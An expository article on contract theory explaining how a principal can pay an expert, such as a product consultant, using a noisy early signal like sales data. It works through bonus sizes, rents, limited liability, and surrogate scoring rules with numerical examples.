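# Paying experts on a noisy signal when the truth cannot be contracted on

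## How can a principal pay an expert whose answer cannot be checked in time?

In contract theory, the problem of delegated expertise arises when someone hires a specialist to form a judgement but can't see how carefully the specialist worked or, until much later, whether the answer was right. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) gives the example of a firm that hires a consultant to predict the long-run profitability of a new product. The firm must pay the consultant years before those profits are known, but it can tie the fee to early data on sales, growth, market penetration and customer satisfaction. These figures tend to go with lasting profits, but they can mislead, because a product can sell well for six months on novelty and then stop selling. How much useful work the firm gets for its money depends on how often the early figures mislead.

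The modern theory of pay under imperfect measurement dates from the late 1970s. In 1979, Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell each published an analysis of how employers should pay an employee whose performance they observe only imperfectly (Nobel Prize, *Popular information*, 2016). *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) traces the study of delegated expertise to papers by Lambert (1986), Demski and Sappington (1987) and Osband (1989). According to *Contracts for acquiring information* (Clark and Reggiani, 2021), Osband studied a forecaster who makes costly observations for a client who knows neither what each observation costs nor how many the forecaster made.

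### Who does what, and when

In Xia's example, the firm is the principal, the party who needs the work done, and the consultant is the expert. (The usual word for anyone hired to do work, including farming or selling, is agent.) The state is the fact the principal cares about, here whether the product will prove profitable. The expert investigates the state but cannot change it. Only the expert sees the findings of the investigation. The principal gets a report, which may not match the findings. The signal is an imperfect measurement of the state, here the early sales data. A reading is a particular outcome of the signal, such as strong sales.

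The signal is useful because a contract can refer to it. Rasmusen (2005) points out in *Moral Hazard* that models of this kind have courts in the background, which punish a breach of contract when somebody can prove it with public information. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* gives the example of tomorrow's rain. People can insure against rain or bet on it, but they can't insure against feeling discouraged tomorrow. Many separate witnesses would confidently give the same answer about whether it rained. Economists call a fact contractible if the parties can observe it and prove it in time for pay to depend on it. Long-run profits fail this test only because of timing, since any accountant could establish them in ten years.

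At the start of Xia's model, whether the product will succeed in the long run is already settled, but nobody knows the answer. The firm offers the consultant a contract before it has any sales data, and the consultant accepts or declines. A consultant who accepts decides what to investigate and how thoroughly, and spends time and money doing so. After seeing the findings, the consultant sends a report. The firm pays once the sales data arrive. A contract therefore lists a payment for each combination of report and sales reading. With two possible reports ("profitable" and "unprofitable") and two readings (strong and weak sales), it lists four payments.

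The consultant must report before seeing the sales data, because otherwise they could write a report to match the data. In the model, a reading must also arrive whatever the report contains. In the product example, this holds only if the firm will launch regardless of the advice and wants it for another decision, such as how large a factory to build.

### Hidden effort and hidden findings

Rasmusen separates hidden actions from hidden knowledge, a distinction he credits to Arrow. An insurer cannot watch how carefully a policyholder guards against theft, and a landowner cannot watch how hard a sharecropper farms, so these are hidden actions. A bank has hidden knowledge because it knows more than its deposit insurer about how safe its loans are.

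An expert can both shirk and misreport. The consultant can skip the market research and write something plausible, and the firm will not be able to tell. Or the consultant can do the research, conclude that the product will fail, and report the opposite because the contract pays more for good news. Fixing one of these problems can make the other worse. A flat fee removes any reason to misreport, but also any reason to do the research. A larger fee for the report "profitable" does not help, since the consultant can send that report without doing any research, so pay has to depend on something besides the report.

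### What the contract can refer to

In the most favourable case, pay can depend on the findings themselves. Yoder (2022), in *Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers*, considers a government that subsidises a drug company's tests of a new vaccine. US law requires drug companies to register their clinical trials and report the results in a public database, so the company can neither falsify nor hide its findings. Yoder calls such findings hard information. Even with hard information, pay cannot depend on everything the expert planned to do. A lawyer looking for evidence of liability might stop after a few documents if they show gross negligence. The client then sees strong evidence but never learns how long the lawyer would have searched had those documents been useless, and so cannot pay for that part of the plan.

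A lot of expertise falls outside this case. Yoder excludes advice that nobody can verify, academic research whose authors can choose which results to publish, and findings whose meaning depends on work the client never saw, such as the output of a lender's proprietary model of credit risk. Whitmeyer and Zhang give the example of a scout for FC Barcelona, who wrote about a player's running style, balance and positioning. The club already has the goal statistics, so it sends a scout to assess what they miss, which nobody could prove in court.

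When findings are soft in this way, the principal may still learn the truth soon enough to base pay on it. Clark and Reggiani give the example of a financial adviser whose pay depends on the portfolio the adviser suggested and on later stock prices. A racing tipster is an even simpler case, because the result is known the same afternoon, and the principal can pay on it without knowing how, or whether, the tipster studied the horses. Whitmeyer and Zhang assume a contractible state in their main analysis, but concede that this is harder to justify than assuming soft findings.

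That leaves the consultant's case, where the findings are soft, the truth comes too late, and the contract can refer only to a noisy signal of it. Recruitment has a similar structure. Firms commonly pay a headhunter a fraction of the new employee's salary if they hire the candidate, and baseball scouts receive bonuses when a player they recommended makes it to a team. Whether the candidate is really any good may stay unclear for years, but whether the firm made the hire is plain at once. (The principal decides that particular reading, which brings complications that sales data do not have.)

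The signals in Xia's set-up range from one that never errs to one unrelated to the state. Paying on a signal that never errs amounts to paying on the state. Whitmeyer and Zhang call the situation "hopeless" if the principal has no source of information apart from the expert.

### Why experts differ from producers

Most of the older theory concerns agents whose actions affect the outcome. In Xia (2026), *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, the agent takes a hidden action that changes how likely each state is, and the principal pays on a noisy performance measure. If hard work raises a salesperson's chance of a good year from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, then with a bonus of 1,000 for a good year, it raises the average bonus from 500 to 800. The extra 300 is the salesperson's incentive to work hard.

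Now suppose the firm offers the consultant 1,000 if early sales are strong, and the chance of strong sales is one half. The consultant expects to earn 500 with or without months of research, because research changes what people know about the product but not the product itself. The bonus therefore costs the firm money without motivating research. To reward research, the payment has to depend on the report and early sales together, so that a better-informed report earns more on average.

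Clark and Reggiani's adviser example shows the same thing when the contract can depend on the state. An investor must choose between a safe asset that returns 5 and a risky one that returns 0 if its price falls and 10 if it rises. The chance of a fall is two thirds. One contract pays the adviser whatever the recommended asset returns. Another pays the same amount if the price falls and 5 less if it rises.

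| | Original pay, "risky" | Original pay, "safe" | Reduced pay, "risky" | Reduced pay, "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Price rises | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Under the original contract, an adviser who does no research recommends the safe asset and gets 5. An adviser who knows which way the price will go gets 5 two thirds of the time and 10 the rest, or 6.67 on average, so the knowledge is worth 1.67. Under the reduced contract, the uninformed adviser still does best by recommending the safe asset, but averages 3.33, while the informed adviser always gets 5, so the knowledge is again worth 1.67. The investor saves money, and the adviser has just as much reason to study the market, because the adviser can't affect whether the price rises. The cut would matter a great deal for the manager of the company behind the risky asset, because the manager's effort does affect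 the price.

### Writing a signal as a table

Economists call any source of evidence about the state an experiment, whether or not a laboratory comes into it. It takes the form of a table that gives the probability of each reading in each state. Xia's example includes a signal that is right 70% of the time. With the consultant's labels attached it looks like this:

| State | Weak early sales | Strong early sales |
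|---|---|---|
| Unprofitable | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Profitable | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each row adds up to one, since some reading has to occur. The signal's accuracy, q, is 0.7 here. Suppose the contract promises 1,000 for strong sales after a report of "profitable". The firm would like to pay this only when the product really is profitable, but the promise is worth 700 on average if the product is profitable and 300 if it is not.

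What someone should believe after a reading also depends on their prior, the probability they gave each state beforehand. If the prior for "profitable" is 0.5, the probability that the product is profitable and sales are strong is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the probability that it is unprofitable and sales are strong is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The total probability of strong sales is therefore 0.50, and the updated probability, or posterior, that the product is profitable is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7. After weak sales it is 0.3.

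The posterior equals the signal's accuracy only because the prior was even. If just one product in five succeeds, and the signal is still right 70% of the time, the probability of success with strong sales is 0.14 and the probability of failure with strong sales is 0.24. The posterior probability of success is then about 0.37, so a product with strong sales is still more likely to fail than succeed.

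The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a reading is in one state than in another. It measures what the reading adds to what people already believed. Strong sales are 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, times as probable for a profitable product as for an unprofitable one. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Odds of 1 to 4 become 0.58 to 1, which is the same probability of 0.37 as before.

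The expert's investigation is also an experiment, with its own table. In examples with two states, p is the expert's accuracy after doing the work. Xia assumes that the two tables are conditionally independent, meaning that once the state is given, the expert's errors are unrelated to the signal's errors. If the product is profitable, p is 0.8 and q is 0.7, the expert and the signal both point to "profitable" with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Under this assumption, the consultant can anticipate the sales data only by learning about the product itself. Xia thinks the assumption is likely to hold when the two sides do not know each other's sources. It seems doubtful if the consultant has friends in the sales department.

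Garbling means adding noise to a signal without adding any information about the state. Suppose a careless clerk passes on the sales reading and reverses it a quarter of the time. A profitable product is now reported as "strong" if sales were strong and the clerk got it right (0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525), or if sales were weak and the clerk got it wrong (0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075). Accuracy drops from 0.7 to 0.6. In matrix form, the garbled table is the original table multiplied by a table of the clerk's probabilities. Anyone who has the original signal could produce the garbled one by adding the same random errors, so the garbled signal is never more useful for making a decision. In many pairs of signals, neither is a garbling of the other, and choosing which one to base pay on takes other tools.

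### What the principal pays for

Suppose the research costs the consultant 1,000 in time and expenses, and the consultant would earn nothing by turning the job down. If the firm could watch the research, it would promise exactly 1,000, payable only if the consultant did the work. This amount is the first-best cost. Xia's 2026 paper uses the term "agency cost" for anything more the principal has to spend because the work is hidden.

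Limited liability means that payments cannot be negative, so the principal cannot fine the expert for a report that the signal contradicts. Clark and Reggiani mention that this limit may arise because the expert has no wealth to take or because the law caps what anyone can demand. Ray (2012) notes in *Microeconomics 2* that no real agent could pay a fine of 500 million euros, even if threatening one might work in theory. Rent is the expert's average pay minus the cost of the work. If the research costs the consultant 1,000 and the cheapest contract that gets it done pays 1,400 on average, the consultant's rent is 400.

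A risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. For example, a risk-averse consultant might be equally happy with a certain 1,000 and a coin toss for 2,400 or nothing, which averages 1,200. The extra 200 is the risk premium, the additional average pay the principal must offer for the consultant to accept uncertain pay. A risk-neutral person considers only the average and needs no premium. Xia's 2025 model has a risk-neutral principal and a risk-neutral expert with limited liability.

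## What does a noisy signal cost in the simplest case?

Suppose the new product is as likely to be profitable as not. The consultant can do the research, which costs c and gives the right answer with probability p, or guess, which costs nothing and gives the right answer half the time. Early sales later point to the true state with probability q. The consultant is risk-neutral, and the firm cannot impose fines. Research is all or nothing in this example, but a later section lets effort vary.

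The firm pays the consultant a bonus, b, if the report and the sales data agree. They agree if strong sales follow a report of "profitable" or weak sales follow a report of "unprofitable". If they disagree, the consultant gets nothing.

### The smallest bonus that works

A consultant who has done the research agrees with the sales data when both are right, which has probability pq, or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). If p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, the probability that they agree is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66.

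The algebra is easier with A = 2p − 1 and Q = 2q − 1, which measure how far the expert and the signal improve on a coin toss. Each is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a source that never errs. Since p = (1 + A)/2 and q = (1 + Q)/2,

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = [(1 + A)(1 + Q) + (1 − A)(1 − Q)] / 4 = (1 + AQ)/2.

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, A is 0.8, Q is 0.4 and AQ is 0.32, which gives 0.66 again.

A guess agrees with the sales data half the time, however good the data are. Research therefore raises the chance of the bonus by AQ/2, or 0.16 with these numbers. It pays for itself if b × AQ/2 is at least c, so the smallest bonus that works is

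b = 2c/(AQ).

At exactly this bonus, the consultant is indifferent between working and guessing. Xia follows the usual convention that an indifferent expert does what the principal wants, and in practice a slightly larger bonus would make the consultant prefer working. The bonus also gives the consultant a reason to report honestly, since a consultant who has done the research wins it 66% of the time by reporting the findings and 34% of the time by reporting the opposite.

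The firm pays b with probability (1 + AQ)/2, so its average payment is

c + c/(AQ).

The first c covers the research, and the rest, c/(AQ), is the consultant's rent. If the research costs 1,000, which is also the first-best cost, the bonus is 6,250 and the firm pays 4,125 on average.

The table keeps p at 0.9 and varies the signal. Its last column gives the part of the rent that a perfect signal would save.

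| Signal's accuracy, q | Chance of agreement | Bonus | Average pay | Rent | Rent due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.5c | 2.25c | 1.25c | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 6.25c | 4.125c | 3.125c | 1.875c |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 12.5c | 7.25c | 6.25c | 5c |
| 0.55 | 0.54 | 25c | 13.5c | 12.5c | 11.25c |

The rent depends on how far the signal is from a coin toss. A drop in accuracy from 0.7 to 0.6 halves Q and so doubles the rent. The careless clerk who reverses a quarter of the sales readings has exactly the same effect. As q approaches one half, the rent grows without limit, and Xia points out that the cost can also become arbitrarily high in his more general model.

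The bonus has to grow so fast because, with a noisy signal, a wrong report often earns it too. At 70% accuracy, a correct report earns 0.7b on average and a wrong one earns 0.3b, a difference of 0.4b. At 55% accuracy the difference is 0.1b, so the bonus must be ten times what it would be with a perfect signal to give the consultant the same reason to work.

The expert's accuracy and the signal's accuracy enter the formulas in the same way. If the research costs the same, a 70% accurate expert checked against a 90% accurate signal costs the firm as much as a 90% accurate expert checked against a 70% accurate signal, but gives worse advice.

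### Why a perfect signal still leaves a rent

Even if early sales revealed the state without error, the firm would pay 2.25c for research that costs c. A guess would still win the bonus half the time, so a consultant who did nothing would earn b/2, which equals c/(AQ). The firm must leave a consultant who does the research at least that well off, and this amount is the entire rent. If both the expert and the signal were infallible, the bonus would still be 2c and the rent c.

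Noise in the sales data accounts for only 1.875c of the 3.125c in the second row of the table. The other 1.25c would remain even with a perfect signal. In general, the cost of noise is c/(AQ) − c/A.

The firm would not save money by changing the contract's four payments to add a consolation payment or to shift money between the bonuses. If it pays 100 for reports that the sales data contradict, the consultant gains less from a report that the data support. The firm must then raise the bonus by 100 to restore the incentive, and the consultant ends up 100 richer whatever happens. If the firm instead moves money from the bonus for "unprofitable" to the bonus for "profitable", a consultant who does the research earns the same on average, because she sends each report half the time. But a consultant who does no research can always report "profitable" and earn more than before, so the same total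 in bonuses is no longer enough to motivate the research.

A theorem by Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, confirms that no other contract is cheaper. They study an agent who can pay a fixed cost to learn something before choosing from a menu of contracts, none of which ever requires the agent to pay. The agent's choice works as a report. They prove that the cheapest menu can have one contract for each possible outcome, which pays only if that outcome occurs. The payments must give an agent who has learned nothing the same expected amount from every contract. In the consultant's case, the outcomes are strong and weak sales, which are equally likely, so the two bonuses must be equal.

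Their formula for the cost depends on the factor by which the research raises the probability of the outcome the agent bets on. Here the probability rises from 1/2 to (1 + AQ)/2, a factor of 1 + AQ. An agent who has learned nothing must then expect a payment of c/(AQ), and one who has done the research must expect 1 + AQ times as much, or c + c/(AQ).

The same formula covers uneven odds. If one product in five succeeds, and p and q are still 0.9 and 0.7, strong sales occur 38% of the time. The cheapest contract pays about 12.1c for correctly predicting strong sales and about 7.4c for correctly predicting weak ones, so that an idle consultant earns no more by always predicting weak sales than by always predicting strong ones. The rent rises from 3.125c to about 4.6c because the consultant has a fair idea of the answer before starting, so the research improves the odds of winning by less.

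### If the firm could fine the consultant

The contract for q = 0.7 pays the consultant 6.25c if the sales data agree with the report and nothing if they disagree. Without the rule that payments cannot be negative, the firm can subtract the rent of 3.125c from both payments. The consultant then receives 3.125c for agreement and pays the firm 3.125c for disagreement.

The gap between the two payments is still 6.25c, so research is worth as much to the consultant as before. A consultant who guesses now earns zero on average, and one who does the research earns 0.66 × 3.125c − 0.34 × 3.125c = c, which just covers the cost. The firm therefore gets the work at its first-best cost, and the consultant earns no rent.

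This works for any signal better than a coin toss. The contract becomes a bet of c/(AQ) that the report and the signal will agree. A consultant who has done the research wins with probability (1 + AQ)/2 and loses with probability (1 − AQ)/2. The difference is AQ, so the average gain is always c. The stake is 1.25c with a perfect signal and 12.5c with one that is right 55% of the time, but the firm's average payment is the same. Noise therefore costs the firm nothing if the consultant is risk-neutral and can pay the stake when the bet is lost.

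Xia proves the same for his general model. Without limited liability, the principal pays only the first-best cost of any research that some contract can motivate. The proof starts from a contract that motivates the research and lowers the payments until the expert is just willing to accept. According to *Providing Certainty* (2026), agents without limited liability earn no rent in the standard models that follow Holmström (1979), for the same reason. But in that paper's own model, where an agent decides when to invest, the agent can earn a rent even without limited liability.

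Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, give an older and broader version of the point for agents who produce something. In their model, an agent's hidden effort and luck together determine a payoff, which both parties can observe and contract on. Monitoring means collecting information about the effort itself. They show that monitoring a risk-neutral agent brings no gain, even if it reveals the effort perfectly. Whatever contract the parties start with, they can do at least as well if the agent keeps the entire payoff and pays the principal a fixed sum. The agent then bears all the consequences of working more or less, and the principal has no use for information about effort because the sum is the same either way. Harris and Raviv conclude that monitoring can help only if the agent is risk-averse and nobody can observe the luck directly.

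The firm in this example can't use Harris and Raviv's solution, because long-run profit is not contractible. It can use a bet on early sales instead. Harris and Raviv's agent needs no monitoring, whereas the bet needs a signal with some connection to the truth, however weak. If q is exactly one half, research does not change the odds of winning the bet, so no stake is large enough to make research worthwhile.

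The bet also seems impractical when the signal is poor. At 55% accuracy, a consultant doing research worth 1,000 would have to stake 12,500, and would lose it 46% of the time even after doing everything the firm asked. Most people would demand a risk premium to accept these terms, and many could not pay if they lost.

A smaller fine still helps. Suppose the consultant in the 70% case can post a deposit of 1,000, which the firm keeps if the sales data contradict the report. The firm can then cut the payment for agreement from 6,250 to 5,250. The gap between the two payoffs stays at 6,250, and the rent falls from 3,125 to 2,125. Each unit of deposit lowers the rent by one unit, until the rent reaches zero.

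### When the advice stops being worth its price

Whether the firm should hire the consultant depends on what the advice is worth. Suppose the firm must choose between a large and a small factory before it sees any sales data, and the right size will earn it 12,500 more than the wrong one. The firm would choose correctly half the time by guessing and 90% of the time with the consultant's advice, so the advice is worth (0.9 − 0.5) × 12,500 = 5,000, or 5c if the research costs c = 1,000.

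The firm gains from hiring as long as c + c/(AQ) is no more than 5c, which means that AQ must be at least 1/4. If A is 0.8, Q must be at least 0.3125, so the signal must be right at least 65.6% of the time. If the signal is right 70% of the time, the firm pays 4,125 on average for advice worth 5,000 and gains 875. If the careless clerk handles the sales figures, the average payment rises to 7,250 and the firm is better off guessing.

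For advice worth V, the lowest accuracy at which hiring pays is

q = 1/2 + c / [2A(V − c)].

| Value of the advice | Lowest accuracy at which hiring pays (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 2.25c | 100% |
| 3c | 81.3% |
| 5c | 65.6% |
| 10c | 56.9% |
| 20c | 53.3% |

Very valuable advice is worth buying even when the signal is poor, but the firm would not buy advice worth less than 2.25c, however accurate the signal. For example, advice worth 2c would justify the research, which costs only c, but the firm would not buy it even if early sales were a perfectly reliable signal.

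When the expert is less accurate, the signal must be more accurate to break even, for two reasons. If the consultant is right only 80% of the time, the advice on the factory is worth 3,750 instead of 5,000. Each correct report is also weaker evidence of research, since A falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Together, these effects raise the signal's break-even accuracy from 65.6% to about 80.3%.

The rent itself is a transfer from the firm to the consultant, so it wastes nothing. Value is lost when the rent stops the firm from hiring. With the clerk's garbled figures, the firm does not commission research that would cost 1,000 and produce 5,000 of value, so the two parties together lose 4,000. If the consultant could stake 6,250 on the report, the deal would be possible again at an average price of 1,000.

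## What can a noisy signal get an expert to learn and report?

The bonus for agreement gets the consultant to say which answer is more likely, but not by how much. A consultant who gives the product a 55% chance of success sends the same report as one who gives it 95%. If the firm needs the probability itself, say, to decide how much to borrow for the factory, it needs a contract under which the consultant does best by reporting it honestly. Suppose for now that the research is over. The consultant believes the product will be profitable with probability x and reports a probability r, which may or may not equal x.

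### Scoring a probability

If long-run profits were contractible, the firm could use a method that Glenn Brier published in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. The Brier score is one minus the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, where a profitable product counts as 1 and an unprofitable one as 0:

S(r, profitable) = 1 − (1 − r)²

S(r, unprofitable) = 1 − r²

A report of 0.9 scores 0.99 if the product is profitable and 0.19 if it is not. (The firm can pay any sum of money per point.) The consultant weights the two scores by x and 1 − x, so the average score is

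x[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − x)(1 − r²) = 1 − x(1 − x) − (r − x)².

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero for an honest report, and a report that is off by 0.1 lowers the expert's score by 0.01 points on average. Economists call a scoring rule strictly proper if an honest report earns more on average than any other, whatever the expert believes.

Many reasonable-looking payments fail this test. Suppose the consultant reports a probability r that the product will be profitable, and the firm pays r if it is and 1 − r if it is not. A consultant who thinks the probability is 0.6 expects to receive 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r, which is highest at r = 1, so the consultant does best by claiming certainty.

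*Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) explains that every proper rule comes from a convex curve and its tangents. Under the Brier score, for example, an honest consultant with belief x averages 1 − x(1 − x). Plotted against x, this is a U-shaped curve that is lowest at 0.5, where the consultant knows least. Any fixed report gives a straight line, because its average score is an average of its two possible scores with weights x and 1 − x. The line for a report of 0.9 touches the curve at 0.9 and lies below it everywhere else, so a consultant with any other belief scores higher on average by reporting honestly.

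The curve also rewards learning. A consultant who reports honestly averages 0.75 with a starting belief of 0.5, and 0.91 after research that moves the belief to 0.9 or 0.1.

### A faulty answer key

The firm has only the early sales data, which are right 70% of the time. If it applies the Brier score to these data, counting strong sales as 1, a consultant does best by reporting her probability of strong sales. If she believes the product has a 90% chance of being profitable, that probability is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. In general, if she believes the chance of profitability is x, her best report is 0.3 + 0.4x. She therefore reports 0.7 when she is certain the product will be profitable and 0.3 when she is certain it won't be.

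*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes the same distortion in forecasting, where noise in the data used to check forecasts generally favours those that spread probability more widely. It also gives a correction for noise of a known form. The consultant reports 0.9, the firm converts this to the forecast it implies for the sales data, 0.66, and the Brier score compares 0.66 with those data. The consultant would have chosen to be scored on 0.66 anyway, so reporting 0.9 honestly is again the best strategy.

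But the conversion weakens the incentive because it shrinks every gap between reports to 0.4 of its size. The score squares the gap, so a report that is off by 0.1 loses 0.0016 points instead of 0.01. The score also measures how well the consultant predicted sales, but the firm cares about profits.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, avoid both problems with a score whose average is exactly what the consultant would have earned if the firm had seen the truth. Let e₁ be the probability of weak sales for a profitable product, and e₀ the probability of strong sales for an unprofitable one. The two error rates need not be equal. For a given report, let S₁ be the true score if the product is profitable and S₀ the true score if it is not. The surrogate score is

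after strong sales: [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

after weak sales: [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

If the product is profitable, sales are strong with probability 1 − e₁ and weak with probability e₁. The average score is then

[(1 − e₁)(1 − e₀)S₁ − (1 − e₁)e₁S₀ + e₁(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₁e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

The two terms in S₀ cancel, leaving S₁ multiplied by (1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀, which equals 1 − e₀ − e₁, so the average is S₁. The same steps for an unprofitable product give S₀. Since the average equals the true score in each state, it does so for any belief about the states, and the consultant has the same reason to be honest as under the true score. The construction works with any strictly proper rule, not just Brier's. It fails only if e₀ + e₁ = 1, because strong sales are then equally likely in both states and the data provide no information about the state.

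With both error rates at 0.3, a report of 0.9 scores (0.7 × 0.99 − 0.3 × 0.19) / 0.4 = 1.59 after strong sales and (0.7 × 0.19 − 0.3 × 0.99) / 0.4 = −0.41 after weak sales. If the product is profitable, the report's average score is 0.7 × 1.59 − 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.99. If it is unprofitable, the average is 0.3 × 1.59 − 0.7 × 0.41 = 0.19. These averages equal the scores the report would get against the truth.

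As the signal gets worse, the average payments stay the same, but individual payments vary more. The table shows the score for a report of 0.9.

| Signal's accuracy | After strong sales | After weak sales | Average if profitable | Standard deviation if profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.59 | −0.41 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 60% | 2.59 | −1.41 | 0.99 | 1.96 |
| 55% | 4.59 | −3.41 | 0.99 | 3.98 |

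The gap between the two payments is (S₁ − S₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁), and Liu and Chen's variance formula has (1 − e₀ − e₁)² in its denominator. A risk-neutral consultant would not mind the spread, but a risk-averse one would. The negative scores do not affect honesty either. At 70% accuracy no score can fall below −0.75, so the firm can remove the fines without changing the incentives by adding a flat 0.75 to every payment, at its own expense.

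The firm must also know the error rates. Suppose it uses 0.3 in the formula, but the careless clerk has raised both rates to 0.4, and the consultant knows it. A consultant who believes 0.9 then expects strong sales with probability 0.58. In the firm's formula, that probability corresponds to a belief of 0.7, so the consultant does best by reporting 0.7.

Good estimates of the error rates can be hard to get. Wang and Yu describe the SCORE programme, which asked hundreds of researchers how likely each of 3,000 studies was to replicate, although only a small fraction would ever be retested. *Replication Markets* (2020) tested surrogate scores on this kind of question and estimated both a stand-in for the truth and the error rates from the participants' own predictions. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) also tested the method on data from human forecasters.

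### Running the signal's table backwards

A report's state-dependent payoff is the expert's expected pay in each state, averaged over the signal's errors. For the report 0.9, the firm wants this to be 0.19 if the product is unprofitable and 0.99 if it is profitable. The signal's table turns payments into state-dependent payoffs, so the two payments must solve

0.7 × (pay after weak sales) + 0.3 × (pay after strong sales) = 0.19

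0.3 × (pay after weak sales) + 0.7 × (pay after strong sales) = 0.99

The solution is −0.41 and 1.59, the same as the surrogate scores. If E is the signal's table, t the list of payments and u the state-dependent payoff, the equations are Et = u and the solution is t = E⁻¹u. Liu and Chen's formula is this solution written out for two states.

The inverse for a 70% accurate signal has 1.75 on its diagonal and −0.75 elsewhere. Its second column is a contract that pays 1.75 after strong sales and charges 0.75 after weak ones. Its average payment is 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1 if the product is profitable and 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0 if it is not. The first column is a contract that pays an average of 1 if the product is unprofitable and 0 if it is profitable. By combining the two, the firm can reproduce on average any contract it could have written on the truth.

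### When the expert chooses what to learn

So far the consultant's belief has been fixed. In Xia's model, it depends on which investigation the consultant chooses, and the target is the investigation the principal wants. For example, if the prior is even and the target is a study that is right 90% of the time, the consultant's posterior probability that the product is profitable will be either 0.9 or 0.1 after the study.

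Xia's main results assume that each posterior has a cost, and that an investigation costs the average over the posteriors it leads to. The cost function must be convex, so that a more informative investigation never costs less. He also needs a continuity condition to ensure that the expert has a best choice. The function must be zero at the prior and smooth, so that every posterior has a marginal cost. Its slope must become infinite as the expert comes close to ruling out a state. An appendix extends the results to a wider class of smooth costs.

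With two states, the price can be plotted as a curve against the probability of profit. The tangent to this curve at the posterior that follows finding k has one height at probability 0, where the product is certainly unprofitable, and another at probability 1, where it is certainly profitable. These two heights are the entries of the marginal-cost vector, gₖ, one for each state.

According to Xia's Theorem 1, a target is implementable exactly when its cost is finite and, for every pair of findings j and k,

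gⱼ − gₖ ∈ Col(E).

Col(E), the column space of the signal's table, is the set of all state-dependent payoffs that some list of payments t can produce, with negative payments allowed. It is called the column space because Et is a weighted sum of the table's columns. The principal can motivate the target if and only if payments on the signal can reproduce the differences in marginal cost between the target's posteriors.

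The proof starts from an expert who is about to carry out the target and considers changing it slightly. Posteriors must average back to the prior, so if the posterior after finding j moves a little in one direction, another posterior has to move the opposite way. The change in expected pay depends on the difference between the state-dependent payoffs of the two reports, Etⱼ − Etₖ. The change in cost depends on gⱼ − gₖ. If the target is the expert's best choice, no such change can bring a profit, so

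Etⱼ − Etₖ = gⱼ − gₖ.

The left side equals E(tⱼ − tₖ), which lies in the column space by definition, so the right side must lie there too.

Conversely, suppose all the differences lie in the column space. The principal can set every payment for report 1 to zero and choose the payments for each other report k so that Etₖ = gₖ − g₁. The condition then holds for every pair. Because the price function is convex, an expert who cannot gain from a small change cannot gain from a large one either, so the target is a best choice. The principal can remove any negative payments by adding the same sum to all payments. The infinite slope matters only in the first half of the proof, and only for targets that rule out a state completely, where the expert cannot adjust the posterior in every direction.

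The contract does not need to pay extra for honest reporting. An expert who plans to misreport a finding could equally have planned a different investigation and reported its findings truthfully, and the contract already makes the target investigation at least as good for the expert as any such alternative.

A common choice for the price is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, multiplied by a constant K that converts it into money. The entries of gₖ are then K times the logarithms of the posterior probabilities, plus a constant that cancels in the differences. If the 90% accurate study costs 1,000, K is about 2,717. The marginal cost is then higher for the finding "profitable" than for "unprofitable" by 2,717 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 5,970, in the profitable state, and lower by the same amount in the unprofitable state.

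With a 70% accurate signal, a bonus of b makes a correct report worth 0.4b more than a wrong one in each state, so the firm needs a bonus of about 14,900. In general,

b = K ln[p/(1 − p)] / Q.

When research was all or nothing, a bonus of 6,250 was enough to get the consultant to do it. Under this cost function, a consultant offered 6,250 would do a cheaper study that is right only about 72% of the time, because the last few points of accuracy cost more than they add to the expected bonus. The bonus needed for 90% accuracy must be large enough to make the last gain in accuracy worth its cost, as well as to make research more profitable than guessing.

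The formula also shows roughly how much the firm's knowledge matters. If K is actually 20% higher than the firm thinks, the consultant offered 14,900 stops at about 86% accuracy. If the clerk's errors have lowered the signal's accuracy to 60% and only the consultant knows this, the consultant stops at 75%.

### How a barely informative signal can be enough

If the rows of the signal's table are linearly independent, meaning that no state's row is a weighted sum of the other rows, then the column space contains every state-dependent payoff, so the condition in Theorem 1 holds. Xia concludes that such a signal can motivate any feasible investigation, regardless of the prior, the cost function, or how noisy the signal is. Whitmeyer and Zhang had a similar result for the case where the state itself can be contracted on.

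With two states, any informative signal is enough. The rows can be dependent only if one is a multiple of the other, and since both add up to one, they would then be identical and the signal would reveal nothing. Paying an expert based on sales data that are right 51% of the time can motivate a study that is right 90% of the time, but in the entropy example the bonus would be almost 300,000 for research that costs 1,000.

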